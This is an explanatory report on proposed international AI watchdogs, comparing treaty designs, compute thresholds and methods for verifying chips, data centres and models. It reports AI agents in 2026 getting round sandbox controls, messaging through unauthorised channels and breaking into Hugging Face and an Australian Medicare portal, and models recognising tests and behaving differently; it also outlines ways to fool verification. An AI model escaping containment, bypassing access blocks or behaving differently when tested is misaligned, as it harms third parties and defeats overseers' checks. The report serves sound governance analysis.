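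- **For data centres** above a certain size, for example 1,000 AI chips. The operator would account for its chips, report customers who train frontier models, and turn away unlicensed companies and projects.

Trager and colleagues chose this arrangement partly to protect secrets, since states with leading AI companies would worry about what foreign inspectors might learn. A national regulator could also respond faster to a breach. Small states may be unable to afford one, so the organisation would monitor companies for any state that asked. A state might ask simply because others would trust outside monitoring more. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, once said that people would trust a lift less if the building's owner had inspected it.

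Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell those states AI chips. Trager, Kreps and Harack's short summary of the plan, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, makes the import ban one of the standards for certification, so a state that stopped enforcing the ban would put its own certificate at risk. Normally each government hopes that others will take on the burden of punishing a rule-breaker. Under this plan, a government would have to change its own law to avoid taking part in the punishment.

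Trager and colleagues acknowledge in the full report that the scheme could also unravel. If a few large markets left, others might drop the ban. Software is harder to stop at a border than goods, so governments would need better export controls than they have. Trager and colleagues are also unsure who should run the organisation. They think the great powers agree less about AI than about nuclear energy or aviation, so the organisation might work better outside the UN, as an independent non-profit body or a partnership between governments and companies. Its board could reserve places for the states with the most advanced AI industries at any given time, as the IAEA's does for nuclear technology, but other states would also need a voice.

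Certification has a gap like the one that let the IAEA miss Iraq's weapons programme. A certificate would show that a state had a working regulator, but not that nobody was secretly training a model in its data centres. Inspectors could look for such training, but only where a government admitted them. Belfield regards the two designs as points on a spectrum, and they overlap. His chip ban would apply to states whose regulation the agency had not certified, while Trager and colleagues' organisation would inspect companies at a state's request.

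### A treaty that relies on national institutes

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and outlined their own treaty. They call it *conditional* because developers could train models above a compute threshold as long as audits did not find an unacceptable risk. It would ideally cover military and government models as well as commercial ones. Unlike several other plans, it would not let a joint international laboratory build models that nobody else may build.

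National AI security institutes would have the main role. They would set and revise the threshold, and test models above it at intervals during training, with access to the models' inner workings. They could also demand a *safety case*, a structured argument backed by evidence that the risks stay below a set level. Nuclear power regulators already require something similar. Accredited private firms would audit each developer's security and management. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, would have to identify their customers and report how much each one used.

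The paper's abstract gives the network of institutes "authority to pause development". The detailed provisions are weaker. They let the institutes judge the risk but leave states to ensure that the developer pauses, and they set no penalty for a state that fails to act. Scholefield and colleagues think that trade and a share in the benefits of AI are the most promising ways to persuade states to join, but they do not propose using either as a sanction.

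The treaty proposal quotes the British institute's own view that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, which is awkward for a treaty triggered mainly by evaluation results. It also says the public and politicians may not support a treaty until AI has done visible harm, and so calls for companies to report incidents. It was written before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, the kind of event such a reporting system would record.

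### A company in one state and a data centre in another

Suppose a company based in state A rents chips in a data centre in state B. The planned training run is above the compute threshold, so everyone knows beforehand that the rules apply. Halfway through, tests show that the model can break into well-defended computer networks, which also puts it over a capability threshold. A reader has to infer from each proposal's general rules who could do what.

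Under Belfield's design, the company would have to notify a government before it started. States would regulate models trained on their territory and models made by companies based there, so the company would probably have to notify both A and B. The data centre would send usage reports to its auditors, and the agency's inspectors could enter the building if B agreed. Once the tests had revealed the danger, regulators in A and B could refuse to let the company release the model, and either could try to stop the training. If neither did, both states could lose access to new chips. That would hurt them later, but the company could still finish the run on the chips already in the data centre. Belfield also discusses chips that would slow down or stop without regular permission from outside, which would solve this problem if engineers could make them reliable.

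The International AI Organization would place more responsibility on the data centre. Its operator could rent chips to the company only if both the company and the project had licences, and it would have to report that a customer was training a frontier model. The company would send its plans to "domestic regulators", which leaves unclear whether A or B should license the model. B's regulator could enter the data centre. The organisation's own staff could monitor the work there only if B had asked them to, and any penalty would have to come from B. If B did nothing, it could lose its certificate. Other states would block products whose supply chains included an uncertified state, whether A or B, so the company could not escape the rules by renting chips in a country with a lax regulator.

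Under the conditional treaty, the cloud company in country B would identify its customer and report the compute used to a designated authority. An AI security institute would test the model during training, giving it a good chance of finding the dangerous ability before the run ended. It is less clear which institute would do this, because the engineers may be in country A while the chips are in country B. Scholefield and colleagues report an argument that an institute may get the deepest access only to models developed in its own country, in which case the other institutes would have to accept its findings. Once an institute had judged the risk unacceptable, the member states would have to ensure that development paused. They could also admit inspectors, possibly from an international institution, to check that it had.

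Under all three designs, A and B would in practice have to act together, and no international official could order a halt in place of either state. B can shut down the chips, but the company may already have copied the half-trained model to a data centre in a third country. A can forbid the company to continue anywhere, but it cannot enter a building in B to check that the company has stopped.

### A halt led by the United States and China

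The strictest design would give an international official that power. This design appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which focuses on the danger of AI that people cannot control. They fear that superintelligence, which they define as AI much smarter than humans at all mental tasks, would wipe out humanity if developers built it too soon, so they propose a halt that might last for decades.

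The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for runs between 10²² FLOP and that limit. Smaller runs would remain unrestricted. People could go on using existing models, but could train them further with no more than 10²³ FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already in public use in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, roughly four times the proposed limit. To prevent secret training, the agreement would also forbid groups of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

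A developer whose training run needed approval would have to disclose all its training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would have to approve the run in writing, and either could refuse. They could not take any data away. A technical body with its own director-general would monitor the training, ask for copies of the model and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. In the example of states A and B, the company's run would be illegal from the start if it exceeded the upper limit. If it fell below the limit, two foreign inspectors would be in B's data centre before training began.

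Limits on compute alone would not work for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run at the legal limit could, after two years, produce a model that once needed nine times that much computation. They therefore propose also banning research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. To check compliance, states would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Scher and colleagues believe this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They call the ban regrettable but see no way to do without it.

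An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, which would have to agree on every decision, and either could veto the technical body's actions. In an emergency, the director-general could tighten the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. The draft compares the Council to the International Atomic Energy Agency's Board of Governors, but that board is far larger and can act by majority vote. The Council would also have to approve inspections of suspected sites, called challenge inspections, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries continue to spy on each other.

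A state that broke the rules would first face diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions. If these failed, other members could take further steps to disrupt its work. The wording does not rule out sabotage or force. Countries outside the agreement would get no AI chips and could face the same measures if they pursued superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not exist, that their numbers are guesses, and that nobody can predict how well the checks would work. They also acknowledge that the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and governments might misuse their new surveillance powers. Because existing chips would remain in use under supervision, a state that threw out the inspectors might make rapid progress before others could stop it. They accept this risk because they think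 destroying the chips would be harder to win political support for. They suggest that states begin with transparency measures and build up to the full agreement.

### Conventions that start with principles

A *framework convention* is a treaty in which states first agree on general aims and later add detailed duties in separate agreements called protocols. Scholefield and colleagues give the UN climate convention as the best-known example. They describe two plans for an AI framework convention, one by legal scholars José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas and one by Duncan Cass-Beggs and co-authors.

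Villalobos and Maas argue that separate treaties on each problem would fragment AI law. A framework convention could cover safety, research, technical standards and the sharing of benefits together, with firm duties where states agree and vaguer ones elsewhere. But states may sign it before deciding who faces inspection or what follows a breach. To reduce this risk, Villalobos and Maas recommend that the convention list its planned protocols, set dates for negotiating them, and establish from the outset verification methods and an institution to apply them.

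Cass-Beggs and his co-authors name nine possible protocols. Their thresholds depend on the level of risk rather than the amount of computation. Above a "tolerable" level, only a joint international laboratory could develop a model. Above an "unacceptable" level, nobody could develop one until adequate means of control existed. Someone would have to judge how risky a model would be before it was trained, and no reliable method for doing this exists.

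The September 2026 Call is closer to this approach than to the detailed drafts, because it asks states to explore an institution but does not specify its powers. A body that starts with weak powers can gain stronger ones later, as the IAEA did.

### Where the designs agree and conflict

| Design | Who faces inspection | Trigger | What the body may demand | Who decides | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
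| International AI Agency | Companies and the largest data centres | Training above 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure that rises over time | Proof that companies keep their promises, remote checks and, later, entry if the state agrees | National regulators on each model, the agency on compliance | The state loses access to advanced chips |
| International AI Organization | States' laws and regulators, and companies if the state asks | Training above, for example, 10²⁴ FLOP | Evidence that the state licenses models, companies and data centres | A board of states with and without frontier AI, with outside experts | Other states ban trade in AI products and chips |
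| Conditional treaty | Models, developers and cloud companies | A compute threshold, then the results of tests | Access to the model's inner workings, safety cases and audits | AI security institutes judge, states enforce | The developer must pause, but a state that fails to act faces no set penalty |
| Draft agreement to halt superintelligence | Sites with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, and researchers | Approval above 10²² FLOP, ban above 10²⁴ | Code, data, copies of the model and a permanent presence | The United States and China, each with a veto | Sanctions, then action to disrupt the work |
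| Framework convention | Left to protocols | Levels of risk, in one version | Left to protocols | The member states together | Left to protocols |

The four detailed designs all use compute as a first filter and rely on governments to make companies obey, but they set the threshold at different levels. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds as low as 10²¹ FLOP, in a draft UN treaty by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, and as high as 10²⁵, from the campaign group PauseAI. Belfield proposes 10²⁶, a hundred thousand times the lowest figure. He estimates that even GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that could barely stay on topic for a few paragraphs, used about twice as much compute as Miotti and Wasil would allow without oversight.

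The proposals also differ on which way the threshold should move. Belfield would raise it as companies build larger models, so that it covers only the leaders. Scher and colleagues expect it may have to fall, because better algorithms will make small training runs more dangerous. Both positions are reasonable, but they serve different goals. A watchdog can let the threshold rise if it wants to follow the leading companies, but it has to lower the threshold if it wants to keep a particular dangerous ability out of everyone's hands as smaller training runs become able to produce it.

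Another dispute is over who bears the burden of proof once a model crosses the threshold. Luca Righetti, whose argument Scholefield and colleagues summarise, assumes that regulators will have to show that a model is dangerous. He points out that a model that answers biology questions well cannot necessarily help an amateur make a weapon, and he wants tests convincing enough to justify a pause, such as a controlled trial with non-experts. Miotti and Wasil would instead make developers prove that their models are safe, as other dangerous industries must. They admit that developers cannot yet explain how their models reach conclusions, so a strict version of this rule would stop nearly all frontier development.

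The proposals are hardest to reconcile on China's role. Belfield's agency would probably start without China, whereas the conditional treaty and the draft agreement to halt superintelligence need both China and the United States. An agency of American allies could begin sooner, but its inspectors would have no access to Chinese data centres, and American companies would complain that the rules restricted only one side. Trager and colleagues would let a small group of states go first and use trade to draw in the others. That would work only if the others needed access to the founders' markets, so it would be hard to start without the United States or the European Union.

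## How inspectors could check chips, data centres and models

All the detailed designs assume that outsiders can find out what companies and states are doing with their chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for the American research institute RAND, divides this job into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a state's declared computing is what the state says it is, and that no undeclared large-scale computing is going on. The IAEA has the same two tasks with nuclear material and has done the first much better than the second.

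Most proposals start with computing power because models are hard to examine. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief from 2025, points out that even developers have trouble verifying many properties of their own models. Chips are easier to check because inspectors can count them and one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones.

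In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways of using AI hardware for oversight, ranging from methods regulators could apply now to ones that are only ideas. With a few exceptions, such as physical inspection, the methods most useful for checking compliance with a treaty were the least developed. The ratings are one researcher's reading of the published literature, and secret work may be further ahead.

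### Registering chips and checking where they are

A chip register would give every advanced AI chip an identity number and record where it went, from manufacture to disposal. Inspectors could check the chips in a data centre against the register, much as IAEA inspectors check a nuclear plant's fuel against its records. A match would show that the chips were still where the state had said, but not what anyone was using them for.

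No international register of these chips exists, though Ansari thinks building one would take only engineering work, not new research. The narrow supply chain would help. Besides TSMC, it depends on only three makers of fast memory and one Dutch company, ASML, which builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, therefore expect that monitors could follow every new chip from the factory. Chips already sold are harder to trace. Of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips in the world, analysts could link 15.7 million to the company that owned them. They attributed another 1.12 million to China, and the rest belonged to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that at least hundreds of thousands of chips have no known owner, which is enough for a large hidden data centre.

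Smuggling would add to that number. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips within eight months. American prosecutors broke it up in 2025. At roughly $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports a much bigger alleged case, in which the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC. A register would have revealed either case only if someone had checked who the buyers really were.

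Location checks could show that a chip had left its registered location. A server at a known site sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within a 10-millisecond round trip can be at most 1,500 km away. A cheat can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem nearer. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and cost less than $1 million over several years.

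The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its answers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. The UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions a simpler way around the check, which is to rent chips that are legally in another country.

Engineers have already demonstrated such checks on H100s, according to *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. An American bill, the Chip Security Act, would require security mechanisms on exported AI chips, which could include location checks. In July 2026 supporters expected it to become part of the Senate's annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). Nvidia says it wants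 no "kill switches" in its chips. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies on its page *The Chip Security Act* that the bill forbids them, but the clause it quotes states only that the bill does not require them. The bill serves American export controls, so an international watchdog would see the results of these checks only if the American government or the chips' owners agreed to share them.

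### Finding large sites from outside

Registers miss chips that nobody has declared, so inspectors would also have to look for hidden data centres. A large one's cooling equipment is visible in satellite images, and infrared cameras can pick up its heat. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find sites above 10 megawatts (MW), enough to run about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI, a research group, used satellite pictures, building permits and company documents to locate sites that hold 15 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips. It looked only for large sites, so a government with its own satellites and informants should be able to find more.

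Electricity use can also help inspectors find data centres. Scher and colleagues propose that governments look for buildings that draw unusual amounts of power and then send someone to visit them. They note that power lines to such sites are visible even on public satellite pictures, but so are the lines to aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use similar amounts of power. The Gulf has many of both, so a large power line there would be weak evidence of a data centre. Governments also treat electricity records as less secret than most intelligence, which makes the records easier to share with an international body.

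Together, satellites and electricity meters can already show that a site is large enough to train a frontier model, but not that it is training one, because climate simulations and other scientific computing also use a lot of power for long periods. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm. To avoid detection, a state could spread its chips across many ordinary-looking buildings, each too small to attract attention.

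### Inspecting data centres

Inspectors at a data centre could count the chips, compare their numbers with the register and install cameras to make sure nobody removed any. Scher and Thiergart say governments could start this immediately, and Ansari also lists physical inspection among the methods ready for use. Inspectors would need only permission to enter. But a rack of chips looks the same whether it is answering customers' questions or training a new model, so counting them shows only how much computing the site could do.

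Inspectors would learn more by talking to staff. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes the methods that need the least preparation. These could reveal a secret training run, a hidden site or a false test result without new technology. How well they work depends on how many people know about the breach and how loyal those people are, and a government that is breaking the rules can threaten anyone who might talk.

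Koopmanschap and Barten suggest turning off the chips at any site that inspectors cannot otherwise verify. Inspectors can confirm that a building is drawing no power, and nobody can train a model there without it. This is the most reliable check, but it also stops all the data centre's legitimate work.

### How long a training run takes

How often inspectors need to visit depends on how quickly a data centre could break the rules. Take two sites, one of 200 MW and one of 5 gigawatts (GW), the sizes planned for the first stage and the whole of an AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Suppose that the rules apply to training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold Belfield proposed. The time for a run of that size is:

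*total operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second of each chip × utilisation)*

- **Power per chip:** 1 kilowatt. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 MW with about 10,000 H100s. The chip itself draws 700 watts, according to Scher and colleagues, and cooling and other equipment use the rest.
- **Chip speed:** 10¹⁵ operations per second, slightly above Nvidia's own rating of the H100 for the 16-bit arithmetic that is common in training.
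- **Utilisation:** 40 per cent, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. Meta reported 38 to 43 per cent for the largest of its Llama 3 models in 2024.

The 200 MW site has 200,000 chips, which together perform 8 × 10¹⁹ useful operations per second. They would finish the run in 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks. The 5 GW site has 25 times as many chips and would need about 14 hours. The table also includes a 10 MW site, about the smallest that satellites reliably detect, and the lower limit of 10²⁴ FLOP from the draft agreement to halt superintelligence.

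| Size of site | H100 chips | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP | Share of the site's yearly capacity that 10²⁶ FLOP takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 10,000 | 3 days | 9–10 months | 79% |
| 200 MW | 200,000 | 3.5 hours | 2 weeks | 4% |
| 5 GW | 5 million | 8 minutes | 14 hours | 0.16% |

These are rough figures. Chips that did three times as much work per watt would cut the two weeks to five days. If utilisation fell to 20 per cent because millions of chips worked together badly, the 5 GW site would need a little over a day. Companies may train for months and use far more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but they would still pass that threshold within the first days or weeks.

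The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of plutonium within about a month. The 200 MW site could complete its run in half that time, and the 5 GW site could complete about fifty in a month. Between two yearly visits, the smaller site could finish 25 runs and the larger one more than 600. Yearly visits would be useful for counting chips and maintaining cameras, but they could not stop a forbidden run. They could reveal one afterwards if the site kept records that nobody could alter, but by then the developer would have the finished model and could have copied it anywhere.

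A cheat would probably use only part of the site. Taking a tenth of the chips would draw less attention, but the run would take longer. At the 200 MW site it would take nearly five months, which gives inspectors a better chance of catching it, but at the 5 GW site it would take only six days. Even if inspectors could account for 99 per cent of the computing at the 5 GW site over a year, the missing 1 per cent would be enough for six forbidden runs (see the last column of the table). The IAEA has a similar problem with measurement errors at large plants. A check meant to stop a run at a big data centre would have to operate continuously and be very precise.

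### Proving what the chips did

Cloud companies already record which customer used which chips, for how long and with how much power, for billing. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests that they should also confirm that a developer has notified its government or an international body before they provide chips for a large run. The Board considers this technically feasible. It would work less well against a company that owned its data centre or a government that told the cloud company to lie.

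A developer could also keep evidence of the training. Ansari describes a proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, in which the system regularly saves the model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. It computes a short code, called a hash, from each saved copy and deposits the code with the inspectors. Any later change to a copy would change its hash, so the developer could not alter the record unnoticed. Inspectors would pick a few stretches of training at random, rerun each from one saved copy and check whether it produced the next. They would use a computer that both sides trusted, to protect the developer's secrets.

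This would show that the declared run took place as described. To show that there was no other run, inspectors would have to add up all the declared work and compare it with what the chips could have done in that time. A dishonest operator could understate the efficiency of its declared work and use the spare computing capacity for undeclared work. Baker and colleagues list estimating a workload's best possible efficiency as an unsolved research problem.

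Nobody has yet made such records secure and efficient enough for frontier training. *OVIG* (2026), a paper on checking outsourced training, describes purely mathematical proofs as computationally demanding and hard to use on large models. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes records that an inspector could check through hashing that needs little computation, even if the developer wanted to forge them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device that would record all data entering or leaving a group of chips. The device is still a design, and finding undeclared chips would require other methods.

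Sensors outside the chip are closer to practical use. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded its current for 23.4 hours. A program learned the patterns of current produced when the chip was idle or running a finished model, and raised an alarm at any other pattern. It detected all 188 episodes in which Kimpson had hidden bursts of training among permitted work, typically within three seconds. Unlike earlier programs that learned from examples of training, it did not require its designers to predict how an operator might cheat.

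The method fails if the operator can tamper with the first recordings. Slipping 90 seconds of training into the 28 minutes used to set the alarm level made the program miss one kind of hidden training completely. It raised no alarm on permitted work, so an inspector would not have noticed the fault. Running some ordinary training as a test would not have revealed it either, because the program still detected ordinary training. Kimpson did not test an operator who kept adjusting the disguise to fool the detector.

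Scale is another problem. The program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on one chip. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if 200,000 chips each produced false alarms that often, inspectors would get about 23,000 an hour. They could reduce the number by responding only when thousands of chips triggered alarms together, as would happen during a frontier training run, but nobody has shown that this works in a real data centre.

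The most ambitious approach would build the check into the hardware. H100 chips already contain counters that track how many operations they perform, but these are designed for finding faults, and an owner could tamper with them. A design called FlexHEG would add a second processor in a sealed case, which would monitor everything the AI chip did and erase its own secret keys if someone opened the case. Ansari found no working prototype of such a meter. By one estimate, development would take 18 months to four years, and it would be another four years before enough data centres had the new chips. Some experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board expected production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while others thought it impossible.

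Ansari argues that hardware like this should be too expensive for a company to defeat, and that a state which attacked its own chips should leave traces for inspectors to find. IAEA seals work on the same principle. This standard is more realistic than requiring the hardware to be unbreakable, but it brings back the need for visits, since somebody has to look for the traces. It also does not help if a government has persuaded the manufacturer to build in a secret weakness.

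### Testing the finished model

Inspectors have to test a model to find out whether it is dangerous, as national AI security institutes already do when developers let them. An international body would also have to deal with developers who do not want to hand over their models and testers who do not want to reveal their questions, because a developer that knew the questions could train the model to pass.

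*Confidential computing*, a feature of recent chips, could let inspectors run a test on a developer's model without seeing the model or showing the developer the test. Both sides can read the program that connects the two, and it outputs only the result. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says this is already possible for some checks but might not withstand every attack by a state. For the most sensitive models, the Board suggests a neutral data centre that the parties would build and guard together.

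Inspectors also need to know that they are testing the right model. Scher and Thiergart suggest comparing the code and weights being tested with those the company trained or put into use. Without this, a developer could submit a weaker version and keep the stronger one.

Even a secure test of the right model can miss an ability. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) reports that some recent models can also recognise a test and behave differently. In one experiment, models recognised tests with up to 80 per cent accuracy. A model that behaves well in a test may therefore behave worse in use.

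Rost thinks the comparison with the IAEA fails here. A nuclear inspector can measure uranium without being able to build a bomb, but Rost argues that someone who inspects an AI system's abilities must be as capable as the system. Some tests don't require this. If a model breaks into a practice network, the inspector can confirm that from the network without being able to break in themselves.

A watchdog could rely more on tests that find a danger than on tests that find none. A developer's engineers may know how to get more out of a model with better instructions, extra tools or a little further training. Inspectors who lack that skill will underestimate what the model can do and may pass one that is dangerous in more expert hands. They could ask the developer's staff for help, but then they would be relying on the people they were supposed to check. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI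 system trusted by all parties could do the inspecting, though they admit that this depends on AI developing in a favourable way. For now, the watchdog would have to hire people good enough to work at the leading companies.

### The objection that software is not uranium

Critics of the nuclear comparison point out that AI is software. Plutonium is rare, hard to make and radioactive, and moving some of it leaves less behind. A model is a file that someone can copy without removing the original, then send across a border without setting off a detector.

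Supporters of a watchdog reply that they would control chips rather than model files, because nobody can copy an H100 chip or email it. This is a good but imperfect answer for the period before a frontier model exists, since chips emit no radiation and are easier to smuggle than plutonium. There are also four ways in which controlling chips does not control what AI can do.

**Copied weights.** Once a company publishes a model's weights or a thief steals them, other people can run the model without training it again. Gomes notes that by 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and people could run compressed versions of some on ordinary computers. No chip register would record those computers. A watchdog could check a model before release and require good protection against theft, and the size of frontier models may make a theft easier to notice. But the watchdog could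 not recall a copy, whereas the IAEA can at least hope to find missing plutonium and put it back under seal.

**More efficient training.** Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain in training efficiency. At that rate, a 10 MW site could within three years train a model in the two weeks that a 200 MW site needs today. Satellites may miss sites smaller than 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searches for hidden data centres will fail before monitoring of known ones does. Developers can also train a large model in a permitted place and use its answers to teach a smaller one, which may stay below the threshold.

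*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an expert panel lower the threshold whenever tests show that smaller training runs have reached the same performance. This would keep the rule up to date, but each reduction would bring more companies and buildings under inspection, and a watchdog that began with a handful of sites could end up inspecting thousands.

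A developer could try to hide a training run by splitting it among several sites. Twenty sites of 10 MW have as many chips as one of 200 MW. Until recently, such sites could not have trained a model together well, because the chips in a training run had to exchange huge amounts of data. New methods need much less. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) over the internet across continents. In one project, the sites exchanged results only every 38 minutes. These models are far behind the most advanced ones, and it is unclear whether the methods will catch up.

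Partly for this reason, Scher and Thiergart want monitors to track individual chips as well as buildings. A registered chip stays on record even if its owner moves it to a small site. They also suggest limiting how much data can pass between groups of perhaps 128 chips. Each group could still be used to answer users' questions, which takes little outside traffic, but could not easily join a larger training run. In a passage that Ansari quotes, Al Ramiah and colleagues doubt that such limits will stay useful as the new methods improve.

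**Abilities gained after training.** Further training for a special purpose usually takes less than 1 per cent of the original computing, so it can change what a model does without coming near any threshold. Gomes cites an experiment in which training on ten examples, for less than 20 cents, weakened a model's safeguards. Companies can also get better results from a finished model by using more time and computing power for each answer. A monitor like Kimpson's would not flag this, because it treats running a finished model as permitted work.

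## Arguments for and against an AI watchdog

Supporters of an AI watchdog need to show only that it would handle some problem better than companies and national governments can on their own, not that its checks would catch everything. They usually point to harm that crosses borders, to rivals who will not hold back without proof that others are doing the same, and to the many countries that cannot test frontier models. Some opponents reject any international watchdog, while others object only to founding one now or to modelling it on the IAEA.

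### Harm that crosses borders

In 2026 several AI *agents*, models that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks by themselves, broke into other organisations' computers while their developers were testing them. The best-documented case happened in July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well its models could break into software, with weaker safeguards than usual. The agents got round the controls that kept them off the internet, exchanged messages through unauthorised channels, and entered Hugging Face's systems while looking for answers to their test problems. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made it public. OpenAI had missed earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before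 Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Hugging Face is also an American company, so an Australian case from the previous month is a better example of cross-border harm. On 18 June an OpenAI agent was looking up Australia's public spending on medicines as part of an internal test. When a statistics portal run by Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some information, the agent got round the block and reached files that were not public. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes OpenAI as saying that these files contained aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

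OpenAI noticed the intrusion in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a public mailbox, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The government's own systems had not detected the intrusion. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised to find out why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Australia therefore learned of the breach only because OpenAI had searched its own records and decided to report what it found. OpenAI and Anthropic later acknowledged to the Australian parliament that such reports were voluntary, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

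Parliamentarians for Global Action, an international network of legislators, argues that responsibility for AI cannot rest only with the countries that build frontier models. Other countries are putting AI into public services and critical infrastructure without any say in how companies build or release it. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed the network's declaration, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. The Medicare breach strengthens the network's argument because it shows that a model can cause problems in a country before anyone there has bought it.

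One argument against a watchdog is that the harm so far has been small. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact of the Medicare breach "relatively minor", and a government review found that the agent had not accessed sensitive personal data. Human hackers also attack across borders, and governments pursue them without an international inspectorate. But police can look for a human hacker who intended the attack, whereas OpenAI says it did not intend its agents' actions. It also expects other developers' models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon.

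The incidents support some kinds of watchdog more than others. The September 2026 Call demands independent tests before release, but these would have come too late, because the incidents took place during earlier testing, before the models reached customers. In the Hugging Face case, the danger came from a test for dangerous abilities. Stricter rules for isolating models under test might have prevented the break-ins, and Australia would have learned of them sooner if there had been a duty to report incidents. An international body could set both requirements without employing inspectors.

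### Restraint between rivals

A company or state that slows down on its own may lose its lead. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned in September 2026 that the world "cannot afford a race to the bottom on AI safety", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*. In July, 1,134 employees of companies that build frontier AI had signed an open letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among them. The campaign group ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* goes further, calling for an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence.

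A simple calculation shows why verification might help even if it misses many breaches. Suppose that two states agree to limit the size of training runs, and one of them considers a secret run above the limit. The run would be worth 10 to it, in whatever units it likes. If the other state discovered the run, the cheat would lose 40, for example through sanctions and the loss of access to chips. It would keep the 10 in either case, because it could copy the finished model before anyone intervened. If *p* is the chance of discovery, the state can expect to gain:

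*10 − 40p*

The state can expect to gain 2 by cheating if the chance of discovery is 20 per cent, and to lose 2 if it is 30 per cent. The break-even point is 10 ÷ 40, or 25 per cent. The state is deterred only if discovery is more likely than that, which is still far from certain.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Chance of discovery needed to deter |
|---|---|
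| No change | More than 25% |
| The state also loses the gain of 10 if others discover the run | More than 20% |
| Inspectors wrongly accuse a law-abiding state 10% of the time, at the same cost of 40 | More than 35% |
| Only half of discovered breaches lead to punishment | More than 50% |
| The run is worth 30, because the state suspects its rival of cheating too | More than 75% |
| The run is worth 50 | No chance is high enough |

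Punishment is a serious weakness of the proposals because of the veto in the UN Security Council. The main argument for mutual inspection is that it can reduce suspicion. If inspectors can reassure a state that its rival is keeping to the limit, the secret run is worth 10 to it instead of 30, as the row on suspicion shows, and a much lower chance of discovery is enough to deter it. But a government that expects the first superintelligence to bring lasting dominance might value the run at well over 40, and no inspection would deter it.

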